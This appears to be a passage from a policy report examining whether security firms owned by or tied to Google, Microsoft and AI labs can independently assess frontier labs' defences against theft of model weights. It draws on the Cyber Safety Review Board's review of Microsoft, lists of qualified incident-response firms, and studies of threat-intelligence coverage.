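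Wiz kept examining AI companies while its sale to Google was pending. In November 2025 it reported that 65% of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list had leaked passwords or access keys on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forbes includes only private companies, so neither Google nor Microsoft could appear. Wiz probably did not choose the list to protect Google, since it was an obvious one to use, but the report gave readers no way to compare the listed companies with Google. Wiz also published it before the sale closed, so it is weak evidence of how Wiz behaves as a Google subsidiary.

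Google already owned Mandiant in July 2025, when hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in the version of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that customers run on their own servers. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal said publicly that at least one of the groups behind the early attacks had links to China, and a day later Microsoft blamed three groups based there. Google sells competing software, so any publicity about the attacks could have helped it. But Carmakal's statement probably did Microsoft little harm, since customers may be more forgiving when the attacker is a foreign state. There is also no reason to think he slanted it, because Microsoft's analysts observed the attacks themselves and reached a similar conclusion.

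### Reports on partners and on themselves

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for simple tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI had closed their accounts. It was awkward for both companies to admit that spies used a product they sold. They also reported finding no significant attacks that relied on the models, which suited them both while governments were deciding how to regulate AI. That finding may well have been true of the models available then, but OpenAI held the records of what the hackers had typed, and the outside analysts on the case worked for Microsoft, its largest investor.

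In January 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft was investigating a group linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft's security researchers had apparently seen the group take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service the previous autumn, and had told OpenAI. Microsoft had not published this. An announcement would have helped OpenAI, which suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, but Microsoft also had some reason to avoid a public quarrel with DeepSeek, whose R1 model it began offering to its cloud customers that same week.

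In November 2025, Microsoft published its findings on SesameOp, malware that its incident responders had discovered that July. The intruders had been in a customer's network for months. They hid their instructions to the malware in OpenAI's service, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI product. Microsoft named OpenAI in the headline. It also wrote that the intruders had misused a normal feature and had not exploited a flaw, which was the conclusion more favorable to its partner. That conclusion was probably correct, because hackers have hidden instructions in many services that store text. A reader can check this reasoning without access to OpenAI's systems, which makes this a better example of fair treatment than the February 2024 report.

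Google has reported bad news about itself. In August 2025 its analysts described a series of data thefts by hackers using access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales-chat product made by Salesloft. The hackers mainly copied data that Drift's customers kept with Salesforce. Two days after its first report, Google added that the hackers had also read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its own office software. Google said that its systems had not been breached and that the accounts were exposed because their owners had connected them to Drift.

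Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, to investigate after hackers had reached some of Google's own customers through Salesloft. Mandiant traced the thefts to an earlier break-in at Salesloft. That finding was convenient for Google, but Salesloft published it and had little reason to do so if it thought the finding was wrong.

Earlier in August, Google had also admitted that criminals stole contact details from one of its own Salesforce systems in June. It added this to a warning it had published in June about the same criminals, who telephoned companies' employees and tricked them into opening up their Salesforce data. This hurt Google's reputation more than the Drift thefts did. But a company often has to tell the customers affected by a theft, and the news is then likely to come out, so this admission is weaker evidence of candour than one Google could easily have avoided.

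### A government board judges Microsoft

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an advisory panel in the Department of Homeland Security, published its review of a break-in at Microsoft. The review is the closest thing on record to a test of whether rivals can judge a rival fairly. The department launched the board in February 2022 to study major hacks and draw lessons. Its members were federal officials and private experts, and it could not force a company to give evidence.

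According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a group tied to China broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass that the user's computer presents from then on, and the signing key marks the pass as genuine. Anyone with the key can make passes without logging in. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but never did. Because of a separate flaw, passes signed with it also opened business and government mailboxes.

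The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log available only to customers who paid Microsoft for a premium service. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including a thief inside the company and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later they still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

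The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also criticised Microsoft's public statements. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published a blog post saying the likely cause was a file, saved by its systems after a crash, that contained the key. Microsoft had no evidence of this. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

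For six months, Microsoft's customers had reason to believe that it had found and fixed the problem, though for at least four of those months Microsoft knew that it hadn't. The board described this as a choice and did not say what motivated it. Whether the cause was commercial caution or slow paperwork, the error favoured Microsoft. This case is the clearest evidence here that a company's interests can affect what it publishes about security. Because Microsoft was reporting on its own failure, the case is better evidence of how a lab's owner would assess the lab than of how a firm would treat a rival.

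### Who took part and who stepped aside

Under the Cyber Safety Review Board's rules, members had to step aside from reviews of their employer's or a competitor's products, and from any review in which they had a financial interest. Career ethics lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security, rather than members' employers, decided who had a conflict, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a guide from CISA, the government cybersecurity agency that supported the board. The department checked the membership before the Microsoft review. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, said in a podcast interview (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*) that members had to declare all their shares and sources of income and could not tell their employers what they learned.

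Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, leads security engineering at Google and stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft. Silvers said "a handful" of other members also stepped aside, but he did not name them. CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Online Breach Receives U.S. Review Board Scrutiny* listed the private members when the review began. Two of them, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, are missing from the review's list of participants, and the board did not explain why.

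Of the 12 remaining members, eight were federal officials and four came from outside government. Dmitri Alperovitch became deputy chair. He had left CrowdStrike, the security company he co-founded, and was running a think tank, but CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft in security software. Chris Novak worked at Verizon, which, like Microsoft, sells incident response. The ethics lawyers evidently thought these links remote enough. Removing every member with any connection to a competitor would have left hardly anyone who had worked in the security industry.

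Google's employee stepped aside from the deliberations, but Google still supplied evidence. Google, Mandiant and Wiz were among the 20 organisations that briefed the board, along with CrowdStrike, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft itself. The board wanted to know what good security looked like at other cloud companies, and only those companies could tell it. According to a post on Google's blog, *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* (Manfra and Snyder, 2024), Google gave the board previously undisclosed details of how it had responded to a Chinese break-in in 2009. The board's report praised the changes Google made after that break-in.

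Most of the main findings do not depend on these briefings. Microsoft supplied the facts about the key and the uncorrected post, and the State Department showed that it had spotted the intrusion first. The finding that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked is more open to question, because those companies were describing their own defences and had reason to describe them favourably. The board did not test those defences, as far as its report shows. It spoke to at least four of Microsoft's competitors, so one company could not easily have invented a standard that the others did not meet, but all of them would have benefited from the comparison.

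Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a U.S. House committee in June 2024 that it was "probably a mistake" to have competitors' employees on the board. This criticism carries little weight for this review, because Adkins had stepped aside. Smith didn't dispute the findings, and he told the committee that the board's words about Microsoft's culture were well taken. Silvers said that Microsoft had agreed to implement every recommendation. A company that its rivals had treated unfairly would probably have contested more than the board's membership, although Microsoft also had an important customer to keep happy.

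That customer was the federal government, whose officials made up two-thirds of the panel. Removing people with commercial interests still left these officials, who had an interest in blaming the supplier because their agencies had bought Microsoft's products and some of the victims were government departments. However, they also recommended changes to the government's own programme for approving cloud services.

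### How Google used the report

The board released its report in April 2024, and on May 20 Google began using it to sell Workspace. Manfra and Snyder, two Google executives, argued in their post that governments should stop relying on one supplier for most of their software, and ended by offering public agencies favourable prices. They did not name Microsoft, but Google's brochure from the same month, *A more secure alternative*, quoted the board at length and concluded that Microsoft appeared "unable to keep their systems and therefore their customers' data safe". The board had not gone that far. It had called for an overhaul of Microsoft's security culture and thanked the company for its full cooperation.

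The brochure also quoted the board's praise for Google. Google had briefed the board on its own defences, and could now show customers a favourable description of them in a government report. The description may be accurate, but customers might not realise that some of the information behind it came from Google.

As part of the sales campaign, Google offered customers who switched from Microsoft special prices on Mandiant's incident-response service, according to Dark Reading's *Google Pitches Workspace as Microsoft Email Alternative, Citing CSRB Report* (2024). Mandiant had given evidence to a review of Microsoft, and Google, its parent company, then used that review to sell Mandiant's services. Nothing suggests that Mandiant slanted its evidence with this in mind. Nine days after the campaign began, *Transform Your Agency's Security Posture with a New Offer from Workspace* (Sinha and Houlihan,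 2024) again linked the board's findings to discounted software for public agencies.

Other companies behaved much as Google did. Axios' *Google tries to win over Microsoft's government cyber business* (2024) noted that CrowdStrike and Trellix had web pages aimed at Microsoft's customers, and that CrowdStrike had added quotations from the report to its page. Trellix grew partly out of the product business that FireEye sold in 2021. Neither company belongs to an AI lab, so rivalry in selling security products is enough to make a company exploit a competitor's failure. Rik Turner, an analyst quoted by Dark Reading, called Google's move opportunistic and added "why not?". He also pointed out that a security company had reported a design weakness in Google Workspace the year before, and that Google had denied it was one.

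If Mandiant assessed OpenAI and the result became public, Google's sales staff could obviously use it. OpenAI could add a contract term banning the use of the findings in marketing, but that would not stop Google from quoting a government report that drew on them. Google could quote such a report even if an unconnected firm had done the assessment, but only Mandiant's involvement would lead OpenAI to wonder whether Google had wanted that result from the start.

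The government reappointed Adkins as the board's deputy chair in early May 2024, two weeks before Google's campaign began, according to a CISA release. There is no sign that she had any part in the campaign. The board's rules have not been tested again, because the department dismissed its members in January 2025. They were then studying Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into US telephone companies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked*. The board's former members include Alperovitch, Whitmore and Novak, according to TechTarget.

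### Which attacks commercial reports leave out

A firm can also mislead the public through its choice of subjects, even if each report is accurate. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) examined 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. It looked at how often the firms reported attacks on civil society, such as charities, activists and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive security services.

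Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society. Civil society was the main subject of 22 reports, about 4% of the total. It received some attention in another 30 and a passing mention in the remaining 30. Eight commercial reports covered the use of spyware that companies sell to governments, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over roughly the same period, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of such spyware spreading from 12 countries to 51.

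When the commercial firms blamed a government for an attack on civil society, it was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres blamed those three countries in 6 cases and other governments, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, in 11.

Some of this might reflect what the firms happened to see, so the study tested that by comparing reports on particular hackers. Of the firms' 57 reports on APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence, 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign in 2016, 36% belonged to civil society, second only to the military. In another case, Trend Micro listed a web address with "tibetnews" in its name among the technical traces left by a hacking group. Its report described attacks on governments and several industries but did not discuss what the address implied about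 Tibetan activists.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because firms give these reports away to attract customers for private reports and protection services. A researcher at one firm told them that a public report needs "something unique", such as a previously unknown flaw. Firms also prefer famous victims and well-known attackers, since reports on poor victims attacked by inexpensive methods don't help sell those services.

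The evidence for that explanation is good but incomplete. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause, and that independent centres have the opposite bias because they look for attacks on civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the detailed cases. The study calls on charitable foundations to fund more independent research, which would help groups like his. The study therefore has interests behind it too, though none of this makes its counts wrong.

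The study did not compare firms with different owners, and its data end before frontier labs had become obvious targets for spies. The bias it found comes from what customers will pay for, so independent firms have it too. This bias would not necessarily lead firms to ignore attacks on labs, because labs are rich, well known and of interest to China. A report on the theft of model weights would be very good advertising for the firm, provided the lab agreed to publication.

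The bias might matter more for which kinds of attack get attention. Firms that favour ingenious malware may write less about simple deception, and a lab that relied on their public reports could worry too little about a false job applicant or a stolen password. Even so, Google and Microsoft have both reported on North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that public reports may miss a significant share of the threats to an organisation. Zeltser, a security practitioner quoted in the same article, replied that companies sometimes have to concentrate on what they know best, and that publicly funded bodies should fill the gap if society wants more.

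### Findings that stay private

Published work can't show how often a firm kept quiet. The public record would look the same as it does now if Mandiant had found a serious weakness at Anthropic and agreed not to mention it, or if it had never examined Anthropic. Incident responders work for the victim, who normally decides what becomes public, and Mandiant's annual report on its investigations gives totals and examples without identifying most clients. Silence about a partner may be a favour to the owner or ordinary client confidentiality, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

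In two of the cases here, outsiders learned something a company had kept to itself. A leak revealed Microsoft's inquiry into DeepSeek, and the review board revealed that Microsoft had left a post uncorrected after admitting it was inaccurate. These cases don't show that Microsoft hides more than Google, because no comparable board has questioned Google about one of its own failures. The review board heard from Google only as a witness.

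The published cases are also unrepresentative of the work a lab would want done. Nearly all are about hackers or flaws in ordinary software. Only the DeepSeek database case involved a security firm exposing a weakness in a frontier developer's own systems, and Wiz, which found it, was independent at the time. There is no public example of Google's or Microsoft's security staff assessing the defences of a lab that their employer owns, partly owns or competes with.

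Firms could make their silence easier to judge by publishing both the date they found each problem and the date they reported it. Microsoft took about four months to publish its findings on SesameOp, and Wiz reported DeepSeek's open database within days. The two are hard to compare, since investigating malware takes longer than closing a database. But with dates for several hundred findings, readers could see whether a firm took longer to report on its owner's partners than on its owner's rivals. The dates would not cover findings the firm never reported. To count those, someone outside the firm would need its clients' permission to see its private case files.

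## How many experienced firms are free of these ties

A government can put an unconnected firm in charge of an assessment, or have one check a tied firm's work, only if there are firms with first-hand knowledge of state hackers and no stake in a lab. Nobody seems to have published a count of such firms. Of 15 well-known candidates, ten pass a reasonable set of tests, or nine if the tests are applied strictly. Most of the ten still do business with a lab or its cloud partner, and many governments would refuse some of them because of the firms' nationality.

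### What the government lists can tell

Britain, Germany and France each vet companies that respond to serious intrusions, so their lists are a natural place to look for candidates.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves incident-response firms at two levels. CREST, an industry body that helps to run the scheme, says in *NCSC CIR Standard Level* that firms at the Standard Level can handle the attacks most British organisations are likely to face. For the higher level, the NCSC's *Assured Cyber Incident Response Scheme Enhanced Level Scheme Standard* (2024) requires a firm to be able to track and deal with an "advanced persistent threat", meaning an intruder who enters a network secretly and stays hidden to steal confidential information over a long period. The definition doesn't mention governments, but it is quite a good description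 of someone who steals model weights in this way.

The firm must also be able to work out which group was responsible, explain its method and state how confident it is. Its analysts must use the firm's own raw data rather than rely entirely on other companies' analysis. The firm must be able to put monitoring software on about 5,000 devices, answer a call within an hour, and have staff on their way to anywhere in the world within one working day.

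Most of this would be useful at a lab, but the standard doesn't require any ability to investigate Google's cloud, which Anthropic uses heavily. Firms must at least be able to collect logs from Microsoft 365 and Amazon's cloud, and copies of machines rented from Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's Azure. The standard also places no limit on who may own the firm.

A firm can change owners and keep doing the same work. Rowe's *IT security companies certified* names five firms that the British government approved in the scheme's early years: Detica, Context, Mandiant, MWR and Dell SecureWorks. Detica already belonged to the defence company BAE Systems. The Finnish company F-Secure bought MWR in 2018, Accenture bought Context in 2020, Google bought Mandiant in 2022, and Sophos bought Secureworks in 2025. A lab choosing from that list today would need to look up each firm's current owner.

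Several other candidates have announced approval since. CESG, the GCHQ department that then ran the scheme, certified PwC in 2016, and NCC Group (2024) described itself as approved at both levels. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence and response arm of Palo Alto Networks, joined the higher level in September 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Raising the Bar for Incident Response* (2025). A firm approved before December 2024 might not meet the current rules. Firms now have to join the Standard Level before they can apply for the higher one, and their lead consultant needs a chartered title in incident response, as Catherine H explained in *Assured Cyber Incident Response scheme* on the NCSC's blog.

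Some very experienced firms haven't announced approval at the higher level, the Enhanced Level. Sophos (2024) announced approval at the lower level, which it said confirmed its ability to deal with criminals who want money. CrowdStrike announced its approval without mentioning the Enhanced Level. Both companies have investigated state-backed hackers for years and may not have applied for the higher level, so the British list can't serve as a full list of candidates.

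Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) keeps a list of firms that respond to the same kind of intrusion. BSI's *Qualifizierte APT-Response Dienstleister* (2020) lists 12. Applicants submitted documents about their services and then explained, in an interview lasting several hours, how they would handle fictional attacks. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence arm, joined after a similar review of its processes and a technical interview. The process tests knowledge, but a firm could presumably pass without ever having removed a foreign intelligence service from a client's network.

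Since 2020, the BSI has added Talos, CrowdStrike (according to Security MEA's *CrowdStrike makes it to the German list of qualified APT response service*) and Sophos (according to B2B Cyber Security's *BSI ranks Sophos as a Qualified APT Response Provider*) to the German list. Controlware (2026), a German IT company, announced in April that it had joined. So at least 16 firms have been on the list at some point.

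According to the 2020 list, two of its 12 firms, Corporate Trust and Warth & Klein Grant Thornton, brought in an outside partner for large malware analyses. A lab that checked only the firm on the contract could therefore give evidence to a company whose ties it had never checked.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, seems to have the most practical entry test. Candidates must meet 213 requirements and then carry out a trial job in real conditions, according to *What is PRIS qualification?* by LSTI, a company that certifies applicants. Firms can qualify in managing an investigation or in analysing computers, networks or malicious code. ANSSI last revised the rules in October 2025 (*Prestataires de réponse aux incidents de sécurité*, 2025). It updates its catalogue of approved products and services at least monthly, so the number of qualified firms can change during a single procurement.

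### Fifteen candidates and four tests

The lists mix international specialists with local IT companies and leave out some of the best-known investigators, so they can't be used to count the firms that could assess a lab. This count starts instead with Mandiant, Microsoft and 13 others: CrowdStrike, Unit 42, Volexity, Sophos (which now includes Secureworks), SentinelOne, Cisco Talos, IBM, NCC Group (which owns the Dutch firm Fox-IT), Sygnia, PwC, BAE Systems, Dragos, and Armadin, the company Kevin Mandia started after leaving Google.

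A firm counts as experienced if it has published an account of its own response to a state-backed intrusion. It counts as free of ties if no frontier developer or developer's cloud partner owns it, neither side holds shares in the other, and it does not depend on one of those companies for much of its business. Ownership and contract information comes from company announcements and press reports, some of it several years old, so a buyer would have to check it again.

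| Test | Firms that fail | Firms left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 15 |
| Has published its own response to a state-backed intrusion | Armadin | 14 |
| Does not belong to a frontier developer or cloud partner | Mandiant, Microsoft | 12 |
| No shareholding in either direction | Cisco Talos, Sygnia | 10 |
| Does not depend on a developer or cloud partner | CrowdStrike, on a strict reading | 9 or 10 |

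Armadin fails the experience test because the company is new. Mandia has more experience of state hackers than almost anyone, but a firm also needs a team and a body of past cases, and Mandiant's stayed with Google when he left. Armadin builds AI agents that attack a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. It would also fail the shareholding test, since press reports of its first large funding round in March 2026 listed GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm, among its investors.

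The other 14 firms have all published relevant cases, though some cases resemble the threats to a lab much more closely than others. Volexity, a small American firm, noticed in January 2021 that intruders were stealing email from its customers through previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange. In 2024 it described how a Russian group had broken into an organisation near one of its clients and used a computer there to join the client's Wi-Fi. An assessor who had worked on that case would probably ask a lab about the risk from neighbouring offices.

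The ownership ties described earlier rule out Mandiant and Microsoft. Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, has long experience of state hackers, including a 2024 investigation of spies who broke into Cisco firewalls. But Cisco invested in Anthropic in March 2025 and in xAI in January 2026. These stakes are probably small, and Cisco's security analysts may never think about them, but Cisco gains if either lab's value rises.

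Sygnia's tie is harder to find. The Israeli firm published an account in 2024 of a Chinese group that had stayed in a company's network for about three years, the kind of intruder a lab should worry about. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, bought Sygnia in 2018 and joined a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Temasek therefore controls Sygnia and holds shares in Anthropic, though neither firm owns any of the other.

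This standard is arguably too strict. BlackRock's funds, for example, have invested in both Anthropic and Dragos, which protects power stations and factories, and they hold shares in most large listed companies. If a shared investor were enough to disqualify a firm, hardly any listed security company would pass. A sensible test is whether the shared investor controls the firm. Temasek can replace Sygnia's managers, while an index fund with a few per cent of CrowdStrike can't run the company and probably doesn't try. This test would still miss some cases, such as a minority investor with a seat on the firm's board.

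CrowdStrike is the hardest firm to classify. Google's growth-investment fund led a $100 million investment in it in 2015. CrowdStrike went public four years later, and Alphabet may still own some shares. A buyer could check the quarterly list of US shares that Alphabet files with regulators. Any remaining stake would be a tiny part of both companies, and an accountant might call it immaterial.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, probably matters more to CrowdStrike than Google does. CrowdStrike has reported selling more than $1 billion of its software through Amazon's online marketplace in one calendar year, when its annual revenue was roughly $4 billion to $5 billion. The money came from customers, many of whom would presumably have bought the software some other way, so CrowdStrike depends on Amazon less than if Amazon itself had provided a fifth of its revenue. But the share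 is above the benchmarks that auditors use in other fields, and CrowdStrike would have good reason to avoid a quarrel with Amazon. CrowdStrike therefore passes unless the test covers sales channels as well as direct customers.

The dependence test is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Listed companies usually disclose customers who bring in a tenth or more of their revenue, but private firms such as Volexity and Dragos don't have to. One large contract with a lab could provide much of a small firm's income without outsiders knowing.

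The table gives the ten that remain, with CrowdStrike included. Years refer to when the case or deal became public.

| Firm | Owner | A published case of its own | Known deal with a lab or cloud partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Listed in the US | Russian hackers at the Democratic National Committee (2016) | Glasswing (2026); sales through Amazon; work for OpenAI |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks, listed in the US | North Korean group behind a break-in that led to ransomware (2024) | Glasswing (2026); large cloud contract with Google (2025) |
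| Volexity | Private, US | Thefts of email through Microsoft Exchange (2021) | None known |
| Sophos | Thoma Bravo, a US private-equity firm | Chinese attacks on its own firewalls (2024) | Monitors Microsoft's security products for customers |
| SentinelOne | Listed in the US | China-linked hackers at one of its suppliers (2025) | Runs its product on Amazon's cloud |
| IBM | Listed in the US | Destructive attack linked to Iran (2019) | Uses Claude in its software (2025) |
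| NCC Group, with Fox-IT | Listed in the UK | Chinese espionage campaign in several countries (2019) | Reviewed an AI privacy system for Google (2025) |
| PwC | Its partners | Chinese attacks through IT suppliers (2017) | Resells ChatGPT to businesses (2024) |
| BAE Systems | Listed in the UK | The same campaign, investigated with PwC (2017) | Works with Microsoft on defence software |
| Dragos | Private, US | Chinese intrusion at a Massachusetts utility (2025) | None known |

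A lab would have less choice than the table suggests. Dragos knows a lot about how hackers get into industrial equipment, which would help in checking a data centre's power and cooling, but it wouldn't be an obvious choice to lead the assessment of a research network. BAE's best-known public cases are almost a decade old, and much of its current work is for governments. SentinelOne mainly sells software, and its published incident-response work is thinner than CrowdStrike's or Volexity's. That leaves about seven firms that could plausibly lead an assessment, although people in the industry would disagree about the number.

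On the other hand, the experience test excludes firms that keep all their cases confidential, however experienced they are. Some of the companies on the German and French lists may well have as much experience as those in the table. DCSO, for example, which Allianz, BASF, Bayer and Volkswagen set up in 2015, has been on the German list since at least 2020 but is hardly known outside Europe. A government could ask such firms about their cases in confidence, and might then find more than ten firms that qualify.

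### Early access to the labs' models

Ownership ties rule out only a few of the candidates, but almost all the candidates have commercial ties to the labs. The commercial ties that matter most for a security assessment may be the programmes that let selected companies use a lab's strongest models before, or instead of, a public release.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first partners, along with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The partners use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products and other important software so they can fix them before attackers find them. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

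OpenAI's Daybreak programme works on similar lines, giving approved defenders access to cyber abilities that it restricts for ordinary users.

A security company in such a programme has a reason not to offend the lab, especially if its competitors would keep their access. The lab wouldn't need to threaten anything, because a manager preparing a critical report would know that the lab decides on access next year. A contract for early access is also harder for outsiders to value than a shareholding, since nobody publishes what the access is worth.

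Early access also makes a firm a better assessor. Someone who has spent months using a model to find software flaws will understand much better how an attacker with a similar model might get into a lab. If every company with early access were barred from assessing labs, the work would be left to people who had never used the most powerful attack tools. That seems a worse problem than the conflict of interest, provided the lab can't use the access as a reward.

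A lab could deal with the worst of this by promising in the assessment contract that the firm would keep its access for a fixed period, whatever it found. The firm should also state in its report which models it uses on special terms. These steps would require almost nothing of the lab. They would remove its most direct way of punishing the firm, though the firm would still hope to join the next programme.

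Other commercial ties involve more money. Palo Alto Networks agreed in December 2025 to move more of its systems to Google's cloud, and Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that its value was approaching $10 billion over several years. Because Palo Alto Networks is the customer, Google, which owns the lab, has reason to treat it well, but moving such large systems to another cloud would be slow and expensive. If Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 assessed Google, it would be examining a company that its parent relies on every day.

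PwC is in a different position because it began reselling ChatGPT to businesses in 2024. Customers who ask PwC's consultants whether ChatGPT is safe to use are already getting the answer from a company that sells it. If PwC also assessed OpenAI's defences, a poor result would make ChatGPT harder for PwC to sell. IBM has a similar interest in Anthropic, because it has put Claude into software it sells to companies.

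NCC Group's tie is much weaker. Google paid it to examine Private AI Compute, a system for processing users' data on Google's servers without letting Google read it, and the results became public in 2025. Doing one paid review for a lab is normal for an auditor, and if it were disqualifying, every firm would lose its independence with its first assessment.

A rule against commercial ties of any kind would therefore be unworkable. Of the ten firms in the table, only Volexity and Dragos have no widely known deal with a lab or its cloud partner, and even they may have unannounced contracts. Volexity would be the only general investigator left, and it is too small to assess every frontier lab each year while also serving its other clients.

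### Which firms a government might refuse

The firms also need to be acceptable to the government that relies on their findings. A foreign intelligence service could pressure an assessor's staff or parent company to hand over what they had learned about a lab, and governments already act on this fear.

Kaspersky, the Russian security company, shows that nationality can outweigh experience. It would probably pass all four tests. No American lab owns it, and in 2015 it published an account of state-backed spies it had found in its own network. But the BSI warned against using its antivirus software in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the US banned sales of its products in 2024. Kaspersky considers the German warning unjustified. Michels forwarded the company's complaints to the German parliament in *Kaspersky-Warnung* and asked it to examine the BSI's conduct.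 Whatever the merits of those complaints, no American lab could sensibly let Kaspersky examine its network.

China has applied the same logic to American and Israeli companies. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen of them, including Palo Alto Networks. If a US-China agreement required each side to show that its labs could protect their weights, probably none of the ten firms in the table would be acceptable to both governments.

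The objections are weaker among allies, though a government might still insist on a firm from its own country for secret work. Six of the ten are based in the US: CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Volexity, SentinelOne, IBM and Dragos. Sophos is British but belongs to an American fund. A European government that wanted to avoid American companies would be left with NCC Group, BAE and PwC's local partnerships. None of these is clearly an EU firm, since even Fox-IT, based in Delft in the Netherlands, has belonged to the British NCC Group since 2015.

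Allies may also care who owns a firm. In 2013 Fox-IT, then Dutch-owned, helped the Belgian telephone company Belgacom remove intruders from its network, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to GCHQ as the attacker. Fox-IT's British parent now does work that GCHQ's own cybersecurity centre has approved, so a Belgian official might reasonably wonder whether Fox-IT would be as free to investigate the same intruder today.

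Officials sometimes pay less attention to nationality than their paperwork suggests. The BSI's 2020 list marked all 12 firms as having their head office in the EU, including FireEye, which had its headquarters in California. The BSI may have counted FireEye's European office or made a mistake, but a buyer who relied on the list to avoid American firms could have hired one.

A government may also turn against a firm from its own country. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of security clearances at SentinelOne because it employed Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had disputed Trump's claims about the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the order did little direct damage to its business. But an assessor that needed classified briefings on the groups targeting a lab could have suddenly lost them for reasons unrelated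 to its work. Security firms that want government contracts have probably become more careful about whom they hire and what they say in public.

Foreign ownership doesn't always rule a firm out. BAE's American subsidiary does classified work for the US government under an agreement that limits the British parent's control. American citizens with clearances sit on the subsidiary's board, and the parent receives the profits but can't see the classified information.

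A similar arrangement could separate Mandiant from the rest of Google more firmly than a clean team would, because the US government can withdraw the subsidiary's clearance if the parent interferes. But like a clean team, it would protect a lab's secrets more than the independence of the assessment.

### Whether one firm can replace another

Counting firms treats them as roughly interchangeable, as if a lab that can't use Mandiant could hire Volexity or NCC Group and lose little. The best evidence on this is *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020), a study of what threat-intelligence companies sell. It compared the data of two leading vendors, which it did not name. The data consisted of indicators, which are technical traces such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that an attacker has used. A customer's security software can search for these traces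 and raise an alarm if it finds one.

The two vendors' data had almost nothing in common, and neither overlapped much with four large free sources. To check whether the vendors were simply following different hackers, Bouwman and colleagues compared their data on 22 groups that both claimed to track. The average overlap was still only 2.5% to 4%. When both vendors had the same indicator, one published it about a month after the other on average.

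The overlap between two vendors' indicators gives an estimate of how much of a hacking group's activity each may have missed. If each vendor saw an independent random sample of everything the group uses, and the second had 4% of the first's indicators, then the second would see about 4% of the whole. The real figure is probably higher because the samples aren't random. Vendors with customers in different industries and countries will come across different traces, so their overlap will be low even if each sees most of what happens to its own customers.

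The result suggests that a lab that excluded Mandiant would lose information no other firm has, which supports keeping it involved. But if each firm sees a small and different part of the threat activity, Mandiant has large gaps too, and a lab that relied on it alone would miss whatever the others had seen. Two firms without ownership ties and with very different clients might well know more between them than Mandiant does on its own.

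The study doesn't settle how far firms can replace one another as assessors. Indicators go out of date faster than any other kind of intelligence, since an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. An assessor judging whether a lab could detect an intruder relies more on knowing how attackers behave, for example that they often steal login sessions rather than passwords, and firms may agree about that far more than about addresses. Bouwman and colleagues compared only two vendors, using data now more than six years old, and either vendor could be one of the firms in the table.

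They also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. These customers were less bothered by poor coverage than might be expected. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, and liked small, well-chosen datasets that they could act on quickly. If most customers feel this way, vendors have little commercial reason to fill gaps in their coverage, and a customer might not notice that a vendor had missed a group entirely. A lab facing a foreign intelligence service has different needs, since a single missed intruder could steal its model weights.

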